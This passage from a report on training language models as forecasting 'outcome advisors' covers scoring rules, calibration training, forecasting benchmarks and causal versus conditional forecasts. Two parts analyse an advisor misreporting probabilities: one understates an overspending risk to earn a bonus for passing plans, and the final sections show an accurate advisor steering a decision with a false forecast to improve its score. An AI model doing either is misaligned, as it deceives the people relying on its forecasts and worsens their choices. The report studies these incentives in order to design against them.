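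The main comparison also trained each of the five models only once, so small differences between the rules may be luck. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times with the logarithmic and Brier rewards, the logarithmic reward had the slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, reversing the order in the main comparison. Its average ECE was again lower, at 0.043 against 0.066, but its three runs ranged from 0.031 to 0.063. A developer who cares about calibration has some reason to prefer the logarithmic score, though not a strong one.

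Of the five rewards, Beta(8,8) produced the worst calibration, possibly because a reward focused on thresholds near 50% gives the model little incentive to distinguish a 5% risk from a 15% one. The model trained with it also wrote by far the longest answers, averaging about 2,700 tokens compared with 450 for the logarithmic reward, so longer reasoning did not make up for the choice of reward.

### Finding evidence and dealing with luck

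Turtel and colleagues gave their model summaries of relevant articles, but an advisor on an outbreak would have to find its own evidence. Ye and colleagues' method, AlphaBet, also trains the model to search for evidence. The model looks for articles, reads them, runs calculations and reports a probability for each possible answer. It forecasts each event as of several earlier dates, using only the articles available by each date, so 1,028 events yielded 3,965 training tasks.

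This version of the Brier score adds the squared errors for all the possible answers, so it ranges from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Giving every answer the same probability scores 0.771. Training improved the score of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, from 0.731 to 0.626, about level with the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.624. With only one date per event, the trained model scored 0.668. Using several dates per event helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

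To find the source of the improvement, Ye and colleagues gave the articles found by the original and trained models to several models without search. All of these models forecast better with the trained model's articles than with the original's, by 0.011 to 0.016. When both used the same articles, the trained model beat the original by about 0.06. So most of the improvement came from turning evidence into probabilities better, and a smaller part from finding better evidence.

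Single outcomes are also a noisy training signal, as the strike table shows. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much this noise matters on school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. In the noisy version, if the correct answer was 30, the model had a 30% chance of being graded against 100 and was otherwise graded against 0. In one run, the model learned almost as well as it did from the true answers. In another, with different random draws, it did little better than a model rewarded only for correct formatting.

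Levy addressed this by training on prices from the prediction market Polymarket instead of outcomes. A small model trained on 512 questions came closer to the market's probabilities than the much larger Claude Sonnet 3.5 did. But Levy's algorithm divided by the standard deviation, which may have caused some of the trouble with noisy outcomes. Training a model to match prices also doesn't reward it for being more accurate than the market. And no prediction market covers what would happen if a health office hired contact tracers.

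### Rewarding confidence as well as correctness

Reinforcement learning on factual or mathematical questions usually pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model then loses nothing by guessing, and gains nothing by admitting that it is unsure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q with its answer and subtract a Brier penalty:

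reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer scores −0.81 if given with 90% confidence and −0.01 if given with 10% confidence. The method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

Under the squared-error penalty, the model gains nothing by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence, even though this avoids the penalty. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its confidence honestly. Under the logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would receive an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Turtel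 and colleagues could use the logarithmic score because their model chose only a probability, not a separate answer.

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Ordinary reinforcement learning achieved 63.0% accuracy with an ECE of 0.37, while RLCR achieved 62.1% with an ECE of 0.03. On six other sets of questions, which neither model had trained on, the ECE was 0.46 for ordinary training and 0.21 for RLCR. RLCR's average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still large. A follow-up, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence a model states while reasoning.

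RLCR could train an outcome advisor to assess the facts behind its forecasts, such as whether the 8:05 train runs on Sundays. The advisor would need other training for the outcome distributions, because RLCR trains a model to give only one answer and the probability that it is correct.

### Keeping the forecast separate from the stakes

If a model gives a train an 85% chance of arriving in time for a flight, it should give the same figure whether the traveller would lose 50 euros or 600 by missing the flight. Small language models often fail at this. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them. Each model first saw only the evidence about a case, such as a student's exam record, and gave the probability that the student would drop out. It was then also told how bad it would be to offer unnecessary support or to miss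 a dropout, and was asked for a probability and a decision. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, the probability moved by an average of 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation, and between a quarter and half of the decisions contradicted the probability in the same answer.

To fix this, Yamin and colleagues trained each model on its own forecasts. They averaged five probabilities that the model had given before seeing any costs, worked out which action had the lower expected cost, and used that average and that action as the correct answer. After training on these short answers, adding the costs moved the probabilities by only 2 to 12 percentage points. Decisions also improved, but models still made many mistakes when the payoffs came in an unfamiliar form, such as a bet or an insurance policy. In the hardest of these tests, 16% to 43% of decisions contradicted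 the stated probability.

This training makes a model consistent without making it more accurate. The correct answers don't include real outcomes, so a model that wrongly gives most students a 60% chance of dropping out would learn to act consistently on that estimate. An advisor would also need to be trained on real outcomes.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether models notice missing information. In half the cases, they replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one about how many minutes the intervention takes. The right response was to give the probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. Without training, models answering directly recognised what information they had in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to between 85% and 99.7%. An outcome advisor needs the same skill when a user gives a budget without saying whether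 the plan must stay within it on average or almost always.

### How accurate AI forecasters have become

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

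"Indistinguishable" here means that the data could not rule out equal accuracy. Cassi's p-value of 0.41 is also compatible with a modest difference in either direction. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better. It also notes that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

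Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputed the finding in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the superforecasters worked largely alone in July 2024 and barely updated their predictions, whereas they normally work in teams and revise as news comes in. It also criticized the use of questions unlike the problems its clients bring, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo.

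Good Judgment's most serious objection is that AI systems may be copying market forecasts. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and, according to its own output, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

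*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the scores of 527 entries and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market price. None was reliably better after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each passes an uncorrected test, which Dominus considers fair because others had singled them out before the analysis. These tests used the market price on the day forecasts were due, ten days newer than the price entrants received, so an entry could lose to it even after improving on the price it was given. But 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard also did no better than someone who copied the older price.

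Dominus also shows how much seeing the market price improves a model's forecasts. On ForecastBench's index, where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's baseline models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. These models lack the tools of the leading entries, so the result does not show that Cassi's system depends on prices. The superforecasters had the price too, and a close match does not prove that anyone copied it. But a health office has no market price to give its advisor, so a ranking earned with prices may overstate how well a system would do there.

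A newer comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, avoids the outdated human baseline. Ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus competed against a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within the range of chance. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in Metaculus's spring 2026 round, with a 95% confidence interval from a deficit of 2.37 to a lead of 4.87. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, now thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters. A year earlier, de Neufville had argued that they could not compete.

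On ordinary questions about public events, the best AI systems are about as accurate as the best people. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, rates the AI systems as equal or better but describes two weak spots. One is AI progress, which leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year. Alexander counts this forecast among the underestimates. Not all experts agree that AI progress is a weak spot.

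The other weakness is in conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else turns out to be true. It matters more for an outcome advisor, because an advisor that compares plans constantly has to answer questions of this kind or harder ones. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. The experts Alexander consulted thought that AI still trailed the top superforecasters on them.

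### Adapting the method to an outcome advisor

Suppose a city completed a vaccination campaign in 2025, and its budget, final cost and number of infections are on record. A developer could turn the campaign into a training example by giving the model the evidence available at the start, a description of the plan, a cap and the rule for applying it. The model would search for further evidence from before the start date, then report percentiles for infections and cost and the probability of exceeding the cap. The developer would score several answers against the records and compare them to calculate the advantages, as Turtel and colleagues do with news events.

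Percentiles need their own scoring rule. Xu and colleagues give pinball loss as the usual choice, and the continuous ranked probability score for a complete distribution over a numerical quantity. If the model states z as the percentile τ and the result is y, the pinball loss is

τ(y − z) if y ≥ z, and (1 − τ)(z − y) if y < z

Suppose the advisor reports 260 infections as the 90th percentile. The loss is 0.9 × 40 = 36 if there are 300 infections, and 0.1 × 60 = 6 if there are 200. Raising the reported number by one infection lowers the loss by 0.9 whenever the result is higher, and raises it by 0.1 whenever the result is lower. These effects balance when the result is higher 10% of the time, which defines the 90th percentile, so honest reporting gives the lowest expected loss.

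Pinball loss depends on the units. A forecast in dollars could produce losses thousands of times larger than a forecast in infections and dominate training. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would solve this but bring back the distortion described above. It is safer to divide each question's loss by a scale fixed in advance, such as the size of the budget, because dividing by a constant does not change which forecast is best.

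Turtel and colleagues trained only on questions with a fixed set of answers, as did Ye and colleagues, so their work does not test percentile outputs. The closest precedent is a small model that Lin and colleagues trained, with mixed results, to give ranges for an agent's remaining costs. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about quantiles (another name for percentiles) to ForecastBench in autumn 2026. These could be used to test such forecasts, but not to train models to make them.

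Training queries would also have to include caps of different sizes and kinds. Lamb and colleagues trained agents with varied limits, which is an encouraging precedent, although the agents learned to control their own spending, not to forecast a city's. The advisor's forecast for plan C should stay the same when the cap rises from 400,000 to 500,000 dollars, unless the lower cap would have cut the plan short. A developer could train for this by adapting Yamin and colleagues' method to pairs of queries that differ only in the cap. Past projects can supply results only for the plans that somebody carried out, so a simulator would have to supply the rest.

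It is easier to have ordinary software exclude plans that break the cap, as Dev and colleagues did in their travel planner. The software removes any plan for which the advisor's stated probability of overspending exceeds the user's limit. It can also check that no excluded plan reappears in the text of the answer. These checks can detect an answer that contradicts its own numbers, but not a wrong cost forecast.

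The advisor's reward should depend only on the accuracy of its forecasts, and the software should apply the limit afterwards. Rewarding the advisor for the number of plans that pass would encourage it to understate risks. Plan A, for example, has a 7% chance of exceeding the office's budget, and the limit is 5%. Reporting 5% instead of 7% would raise the expected Brier penalty by only 0.02² = 0.0004, so with even a tiny bonus for offering another plan, the advisor would score better by reporting the false figure.

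The same language model may also have learned to book taxis or hire contractors. To serve as an advisor, it would need training examples in which tools for doing so are available and the request sounds like an order ("get me to the airport by nine"), but the right response is still a set of forecasts. Yamin and colleagues trained models to report a probability without choosing an action, but only when a cost was missing. When the information was complete, the models were trained to decide. An advisor would need examples of forecasting in complete cases too. Where possible, leaving the booking tools out of the advisor's software is safer than relying on such training.

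Training a model to imitate examples can also damage its other abilities. When Damani and colleagues started their mathematics training with a short round of imitation, the model became better calibrated but gave fewer correct answers on other subjects. A developer who taught a well-calibrated forecaster to keep to its role would therefore need to retest its forecasts.

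## Forecasting what would happen under each option

An advisor trained on records of past projects can learn what usually happens in cities that hire contact tracers. The health office needs to know what would happen if it hired them, and the two answers can be opposite.

### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same disease, half severe cases and half mild. Its doctors gave a drug to most of the severe cases and few of the mild ones.

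| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

In both groups, treated patients died less often than untreated ones. But 25% of all treated patients died, compared with 18% of untreated patients, because most of the treated patients were severely ill before treatment.

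The 25% and the 18% are conditional forecasts. They give the probability of death given that the doctors did or did not choose the drug. An interventional forecast gives the probability of death if the hospital treats everyone, or no one, whatever its doctors would have chosen. Statisticians write it with the word "do", and it weights severe and mild cases by their shares of all patients:

P(death | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%

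P(death | do(not treat)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%

Treating everyone would therefore prevent 125 deaths per 1,000 patients compared with treating no one, although the conditional forecasts make the drug look dangerous.

The correction works only if nothing besides severity influenced both the doctors' choices and survival. If doctors also withheld the drug from frail patients and nobody recorded frailty, the corrected figures would be wrong too, and no one could tell from the table. Beretta (2026) points out in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* that moving from observation to intervention takes stronger assumptions, many of which nobody can test directly. A randomized trial avoids the problem by leaving the choice of treatment to chance, so the conditional and interventional forecasts agree.

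If cities mostly hire contact tracers when an outbreak already looks bad, then the fact that a city has hired them is evidence that its outbreak is bad, even if the tracers help. This problem disappears if the advisor has all the evidence the city acted on, because the advisor then learns nothing new from the choice. But officials also act on phone calls and hunches that never reach an advisor.

### What the record rewards

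Suppose a developer trains an advisor on the hospital's records with the severity column missing. Under a proper scoring rule, the best forecasts are 25% for treated patients and 18% for untreated ones. An advisor that gave the correct interventional forecasts, 17.5% and 30%, would have an average Brier penalty about 0.01 higher and look badly calibrated. Training for accuracy would therefore favour the forecasts that lead the hospital to abandon a useful drug.

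Adding the severity column would fix this example, but a treated patient's record would still not show what would have happened without the drug. The problem is worse for a city, which has only one outbreak and no group of similar, untreated outbreaks to compare it with.

A language model's training data also includes medical textbooks and reports of randomized trials, so its forecasts may be more accurate than forecasts based only on the records it trains on. Testing this requires a setting where someone can try every option.

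### Rerunning a world

The US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for intelligence agencies, wanted analysts to learn from past failures. A lesson such as "we should have double-checked our assumptions" contains a counterfactual forecast, a claim about what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, the page announcing a research programme on such forecasts, says little research had been done on their accuracy. Nobody can rerun history to check them, so IARPA had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. IARPA credits the programme with helping analysts answer counterfactual questions correctly but gives no accuracy figures.

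Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021), in *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, describe an IARPA-funded competition. Teams of three spent 12 hours over six days on 18 questions about "what if" versions of simulated games, such as Stratego. Each member listed causes, gave a probability distribution over the possible outcomes, and revised it after discussion. Combining members' early and final forecasts improved the team's score slightly, by 0.0066, which was a larger gain than any other method of weighting the forecasts produced.

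Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) tried the idea on language models in *ForecastBench-Sim*, a pilot published in June. They copied a saved game of Freeciv, an open-source strategy game modelled on Civilization, changed one thing in the copy and let the computer play on. One change turned a civilization's government into a republic, and another added 500 gold to its treasury. In both tests, all nine models in the comparison made better forecasts on average when they were told about the change.

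A forecast might also change just because a question contains the word "if". As a placebo, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 a hypothetical sentence that changed nothing. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.165 with the sentence and 0.169 without it. With the real change of government, the score was 0.360, worse than the 0.250 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. The model was therefore responding to the change and not to the wording, but the placebo test does not show that it responded well. The researchers call these tests demonstrations, and each changed world ran only once, so luck could have had a large effect on the results.

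### A thousand futures for each world

A second paper, *ForecastBench-Sim: Forecasting Simulated Worlds* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), presented the full benchmark. The researchers run a simulated world up to a chosen moment, write a text report on its state, and ask a language model about the world's future. They then replay the world from that moment about 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a plane crashes in 12 of 1,000 replays, the true probability of a crash is about 1.2%.

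When researchers know the true probability, they can compare a forecast with it directly instead of with a single outcome, which removes luck from the score. The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because the true probability depends on everything in the saved world and the models are given only the report.

The 24 models ranged from Llama 4 Scout to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable. Most ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so the results may understate what they can do. In a small check on the strategy game, five of seven models improved with more reasoning, but all seven still did worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

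The table compares the models with simple forecasts. Most of these use only what happened in other simulated worlds of the same kind.

| Simulator | Question | Simple forecast | Models that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Events between 5% and 95% likely | Frequency in other cities | 17 of 24 |
| City | Rare events | Frequency in other cities | 16 of 24 |
| City | Quantities such as traffic | Changes in other cities | 11 of 24 |
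| Strategy game | Events between 5% and 95% likely | Frequency in other games | 0 of 24 |
| Strategy game | Rare events | Frequency in other games | 9 of 24 |
| Strategy game | Quantities such as territory | Changes in other games | 0 of 24 |
| Strategy game | Events, after a new fact | Frequency in other games | 0 of 24 |
| Epidemic | Infections without vaccination | Changes in other epidemics | 19 of 24 |
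| Epidemic | Infections without vaccination | Epidemic equation | 7 of 24 |
| Epidemic | Infections with vaccination | Changes in other epidemics, unvaccinated | 23 of 23 |

The models had never seen the other worlds, so losing to these frequencies is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it appears. The loss does show how much an advisor could gain from a file of comparable cases. More capable models generally scored higher, with a correlation of 0.86 between overall score and a general index of capability.

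### Rare events

The city simulator is Micropolis, the open-source release of the original SimCity. Fifteen cities ran without a mayor, and the models forecast events such as disasters over the next three to ten game years. On 940 questions, the true probability was above zero but no more than 5%, with an average of 1.5%. Every model overestimated these events on average, with mean forecasts from 5% to 30%. In the strategy game, the mean forecasts ranged from 13% to 34% when the true figure was 2%.

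Errors of this size would change decisions. The health office should hire its generator only if a power cut is more than 10% likely. If the true risk were 1.5% and the advisor estimated it at 15%, the office would spend $10,000 to avoid an expected loss of $1,500.

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers picked the questions. Suppose the reports on two cities look identical, but the true risk of a flood is 1% in one and 9% in the other. A sensible reader would say 5% for both. Only the first city counts as a rare-event case, and there 5% is five times the true risk. This can't explain the whole gap, because eight models also did worse than forecasts based on the frequencies from other cities, which the choice of questions affects in the same way.

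The size of the error also depended on how many questions each prompt contained. In a test with eight models, forecasts of rare events were too high by an average of 15 percentage points when each prompt contained one question, and by 7 points when it contained 50. An office that asks about one disaster at a time might therefore get higher forecasts than one that submits a whole list. GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 65% to about a quarter of the single questions, and the prompt had used 0.65 as an example of how to write an answer.

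### New facts

The strategy game tested conditional forecasts. Each model forecast an event, received one true fact about the next 30 turns, and forecast the event again. For example, a model might forecast whether a civilization would have a higher score than its rival at turn 150, then forecast this again after receiving the fact that the civilization would lose three cities.

When the fact shifted the true probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But on average their forecasts were no more accurate afterwards, and only 7 of the 24 models improved, because the models moved their forecasts by the wrong amount. For example, if the true probability falls from 50% to 40%, a model that lowers its forecast from 50% to 20% has moved in the right direction but doubled its error.

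The models did worst when the fact concerned the same quantity as the question, such as news of lost cities for a question about the number of cities. Updating on such facts made 23 of the 24 models less accurate. Random variation does not explain these changes, because forecasts shifted by about 19 points on average when Lee and colleagues revealed a fact, but by less than 3 when they repeated questions with no news.

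Most of the error was already in the models' forecasts before the new fact was added. A forecaster who knew the event's true probability before that point and ignored the new fact would have beaten every model by a wide margin.

These questions also have the same weakness as the hospital's records. A civilization that loses three cities was probably weak already, so the loss is also evidence about its army. The answers therefore can't be used to predict what would happen if someone took three cities away from a strong civilization.

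### Vaccination campaigns

The epidemic simulator, Starsim, comes closest to the health office's problem. Lee and colleagues created four epidemics, each in a population of 5,000. The report gave the number of contacts per day, the chance of infection per contact, the average length of an infection and the cases up to day 20. The models then forecast five percentiles of new infections by day 40 and by day 60. Separate prompts described a campaign on day 21 that vaccinated 25%, 50% or 90% of the population and cut the chance of infection per exposure by 95%.

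In the slowest-spreading epidemic, the true median of new infections by day 60 was 2,824 without vaccination. It fell to 1,383 with 25% coverage, 494 with 50% and 55 with 90%. A good outcome advisor would show figures like these alongside the cost of each campaign.

All 23 models with complete answers beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, but that forecast was easy to beat because it only copied the course of the other unvaccinated epidemics. A fairer test takes each model's own forecasts for a vaccinated and an unvaccinated population and checks which is closer to the outcome with the vaccine. The forecast for the vaccinated population was closer for 22 of the 23 models, so those models were clearly using the information about the vaccine.

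These scores still don't isolate how well a model predicts the vaccine's effect. A model that overestimated infections by 500 both with and without the campaign would predict the effect exactly but score badly on both forecasts. The health office would still make the right choice between the two options, though it might prepare too many hospital beds.

The models did less well against a standard epidemic equation in the version without vaccination. The equation divides the population of N = 5,000 into people who can still catch the disease (S), infectious people (I) and recovered people, and follows them day by day:

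new infections per day = 6p × S × I / N

recoveries per day = I / 10

Here p is the chance of infection per contact, 6 is the number of contacts per day, and 10 is the average number of days a person stays infectious. All the equation's inputs were in the report. Its estimate differed from the true median by 2% to 12% in every case, and it beat 17 of the 24 models even though it gave a single number with no range of uncertainty.

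We can learn more from this result about how to build an advisor than about the limits of language models, because the models answered without running any code. An advisor with a calculator could solve the equation quickly and then work on what the equation leaves out, such as whether people in this district would turn up to be vaccinated.

### Upper percentiles that are too low

Outcomes should exceed a calibrated 75th percentile at most 25% of the time. In the strategy game, they exceeded the models' 75th percentile 55.8% of the time at 150 turns ahead, and even more often at the four shorter horizons. The models' 75th percentile was therefore below the typical outcome. The ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain 90% of outcomes, contained between 22% and 77%.

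Lee and colleagues looked for the same error in real data, using weekly measles reports from US states for seasons that began between 1928 and 1962. Each of 28 models was given the start of an outbreak as a series of numbers and forecast how it would continue. The true number of cases should exceed a model's 75th percentile forecast no more than 25% of the time. At 20 weeks ahead, it did so 82.3% of the time across the models, and every model went over the 25% limit. On a smaller set, telling the models that the numbers were measles cases did not improve the forecasts.

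The measles figure probably exaggerates the problem. The researchers chose seasons with large enough outbreaks and used the complete record to start each forecast before the peak. A forecaster who doesn't know a large outbreak is coming will guess too low more often than usual on such a sample. The check was also exploratory, and the researchers had first expected the error to be lower percentiles that were too high.

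If the error also affects cost forecasts, it would undermine the 5% rule for overspending, which compares the 95th percentile of a plan's cost with the cap. An advisor whose upper percentiles are too low would approve plans that exceed the cap much more than 5% of the time.

The correction also has to depend on the question. The models overestimate the probability of rare disasters and underestimate future growth, so lowering every forecast would make the disaster forecasts more accurate and the growth forecasts less accurate.

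### Options unlike anything in the record

A city that has vaccinated 10% or 20% of a district before may now be considering 70%. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models forecast the effects of such larger changes, using simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Each of its 37,665 tasks shows a history in which somebody changed one or more settings for a while and a quantity such as processor use responded. The model then forecasts the response to another change, which either repeats an earlier one or goes beyond anything in the history.

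The researchers measured skill as the percentage reduction in error compared with repeating the last observed value. The models' skill ranged from 48% to 85% on repeated changes and from −7% to 50% on new ones. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 84.8% to 50.3%, and linear regression, which fits a straight line to past data, fell from 49.0% to −6.7%.

New situations were much harder to forecast when several settings changed together. Claude Opus 4.8's skill was 75% when one setting changed and 19% when five did. A longer history helped, raising its skill on new changes from 24% with one past event to 58% with 64, but few cities have run as many as 64 vaccination campaigns.

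The effects in these tasks are simpler than real ones. Ashok and colleagues added them to the simulators' output by formula, and each setting always pushes the result in the same direction. They also chose the changes themselves, so the history lacks the kind of bias that arises when doctors save a drug for their sickest patients. The vaccination test avoids this bias too, because the report states how well the vaccine works. High scores on these tasks or the vaccination test would not show whether a model can recover the effect of the hospital's drug from misleading records.

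An advisor could at least warn the office when a plan lies outside past experience. For example, it could say that no city in the record has vaccinated more than 20%. An official can easily check that, and would then have reason to treat the forecast for 70% with caution.

### Simulators as training grounds

Lee and colleagues suggest training forecasters in simulated worlds, and Ashok and colleagues propose something similar. A simulator can run every option from the same starting point, including those nobody would dare to try. It is also fast. Simulating ten game years of a Micropolis city takes about a tenth of a second, so 1,000 replays take less than two minutes.

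Replays would also give a much less noisy reward than single outcomes. In the rail strike example, the correct forecast of 20% would earn the largest reward whether or not a strike happened.

The obvious objection is that the model would learn how the simulator works instead of how the world works. In the Starsim epidemics, nobody dies, nobody catches the disease twice, and people have about six contacts a day however bad the epidemic gets. A model trained on them could become excellent at forecasting simulated epidemics but fail to account for people staying at home out of fear in real ones.

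There is some evidence that knowledge of the program already helps models forecast. Lee and colleagues tested models on 206 true-or-false statements about Micropolis. Models that scored higher also forecast medium-probability events better, even after accounting for general capability, though there was little sign of this for rare events. Some models also confused Micropolis with other versions of the game. GPT-5 Mini accepted 60% of a set of false statements about features found only in later SimCity games.

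The benchmark's ranking of the models agrees closely with two leaderboards based on real events, which counts in its favour, but only weakly with ForecastBench. Much of that agreement may reflect the models' general capability, because the agreement becomes statistically uncertain once the researchers account for capability. The ranking is also poor evidence that training in the simulators would improve real forecasting, since the same models can do well at both tasks without practice at one improving the other. Lee and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether skills learned in their simulators carry over to real forecasts.

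Training an advisor in many simulators, with some of the rules hidden or changed, should make it harder for the advisor to succeed by memorizing one of them. A developer could then test it on randomized trials published after its training, which are among the few real cases where people have seen the results of more than one option. Until such tests exist, simulators look more useful for exposing errors and practising skills such as giving percentiles than for establishing how well a vaccine will work in a particular city.

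### When nobody trusts the probabilities

Sometimes neither records nor simulators give credible probabilities. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed robust decision making for such cases, including water supply and climate policy. Analysts run each plan through hundreds or thousands of plausible futures, without deciding which is most likely, and look for the conditions under which the plan fails. They then try to improve it and run it again.

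Suppose the health office doesn't know how fast a new disease spreads or whether residents will talk to contact tracers. A simulator might forecast these numbers of infections. The numbers are invented, and the example is simplified to four possible futures.

| | Slow spread, residents cooperate | Slow spread, residents refuse | Fast spread, residents cooperate | Fast spread, residents refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
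| Plan A (contact tracing) | 60 | 110 | 200 | 650 |
| Plan C (telephone line) | 50 | 80 | 700 | 750 |

If the office's goal is to keep infections below 300, plan C fails whenever the disease spreads fast. Plan A fails only if the disease spreads fast and residents refuse to cooperate. This suggests a better plan, such as hiring local tracers whom residents already know.

Analysts often compare plans by their regret, the difference between a plan's result and the best available result in the same future. Plan A's largest regret is 30 infections and plan C's is 500, so plan A is the more robust choice, even though plan C does better in half of the futures.

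The method has its own weaknesses. People choose which futures to test, and they can make any plan fail by including a future that is far-fetched enough. Counting the share of futures in which a plan succeeds treats them all as equally likely, which reintroduces probabilities without justifying them. The results also come from a simulator, so they leave out any effect that its rules don't include.

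Robust decision making can also show how accurate a forecast needs to be. If residents refuse to cooperate, plan C leads to 30 fewer infections than plan A when the disease spreads slowly and 100 more when it spreads fast. Plan C is therefore better on average only if the probability of fast spread is below 30/130, or about 23%. Even a forecast as rough as "between 30% and 60%" would have been enough for the office to choose plan A.

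If residents cooperate, the threshold drops to 2%. A language model's forecast of 10% would then do little to show whether the true probability is above the threshold, because such models greatly overestimate rare events. But the office could choose plan A without knowing this, because at worst it would have ten more infections than under plan C.

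## When an accurate advisor gains by steering the choice

Even an advisor that knew every probability exactly could have a reason to misreport one. Its forecasts influence which option the decision maker picks, and the advisor is usually scored only on that option's result. It can therefore score better if the decision maker picks an option whose result is easy to predict.

### A false forecast that improves the score

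The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm showed this in 2010 with an example that Hudson (2024) retells in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Suppose a health office has two options for containing an outbreak. Option 1 has a 50% chance of success and option 2 has a 25% chance, and the advisor knows both figures. The office picks whichever option the advisor says is more likely to succeed, then grades the advisor by the logarithmic (log) score, here with the sign reversed so that higher is better.

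| Stated chances (option 1 / option 2) | Option the office picks | True chance of success | Advisor's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 25% (honest) | 1 | 50% | −0.693 |
| 20% / 25% | 2 | 25% | −0.562 |

The second score is 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75. Understating option 1 improves the advisor's expected score but halves the office's chance of containing the outbreak.

The advisor isn't penalized for its false 20% forecast for option 1, because the office never tries that option. A calibration check wouldn't reveal it either, because only the forecast for option 2 can be tested, and that option succeeds 25% of the time, as the advisor said.

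Even under a proper scoring rule, an honest forecaster scores better on some events than on others, on average. If an event's true probability is q, the forecaster's expected Brier penalty is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance, 0.19 for one with a 25% chance and 0.05 for one with a 5% chance. An advisor that can influence the choice therefore scores best if the office picks the option with the most predictable result, even if that result is failure.

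When there are two options and each either succeeds or fails, the advisor gains from steering if their chances of success add up to less than 100%. The airport traveller's advisor gains nothing from steering, since the taxi's 93% is both the better chance and the more predictable one. The health office's advisor does gain, because the two chances there are 50% and 25%, which add up to 75%.

### What Othman and Sandholm proved

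Othman and Sandholm also proved that switching to another symmetric scoring rule would not help. A symmetric rule, such as the logarithmic or Brier score, takes no account of which results are good and which are bad. Their theorem, as Hudson states it, concerns a single advisor that cares only about its score and a decision maker who always picks the option with the most attractive forecast. In this setting, no symmetric rule can both lead the decision maker to the best option and give the advisor a positive reason to forecast that option honestly. A fixed fee would remove the advisor's reason to lie, along with any reason to be accurate.

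If the decision maker gives up one of the conditions, the advisor may no longer gain by steering the choice. The office could sometimes choose at random, let the score depend on how good the result is, or consult a second advisor.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Steering is one form of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it is about. For example, inflation forecasts change what people buy, and crime forecasts change where the police go. The conference version of the paper, Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025), describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it.

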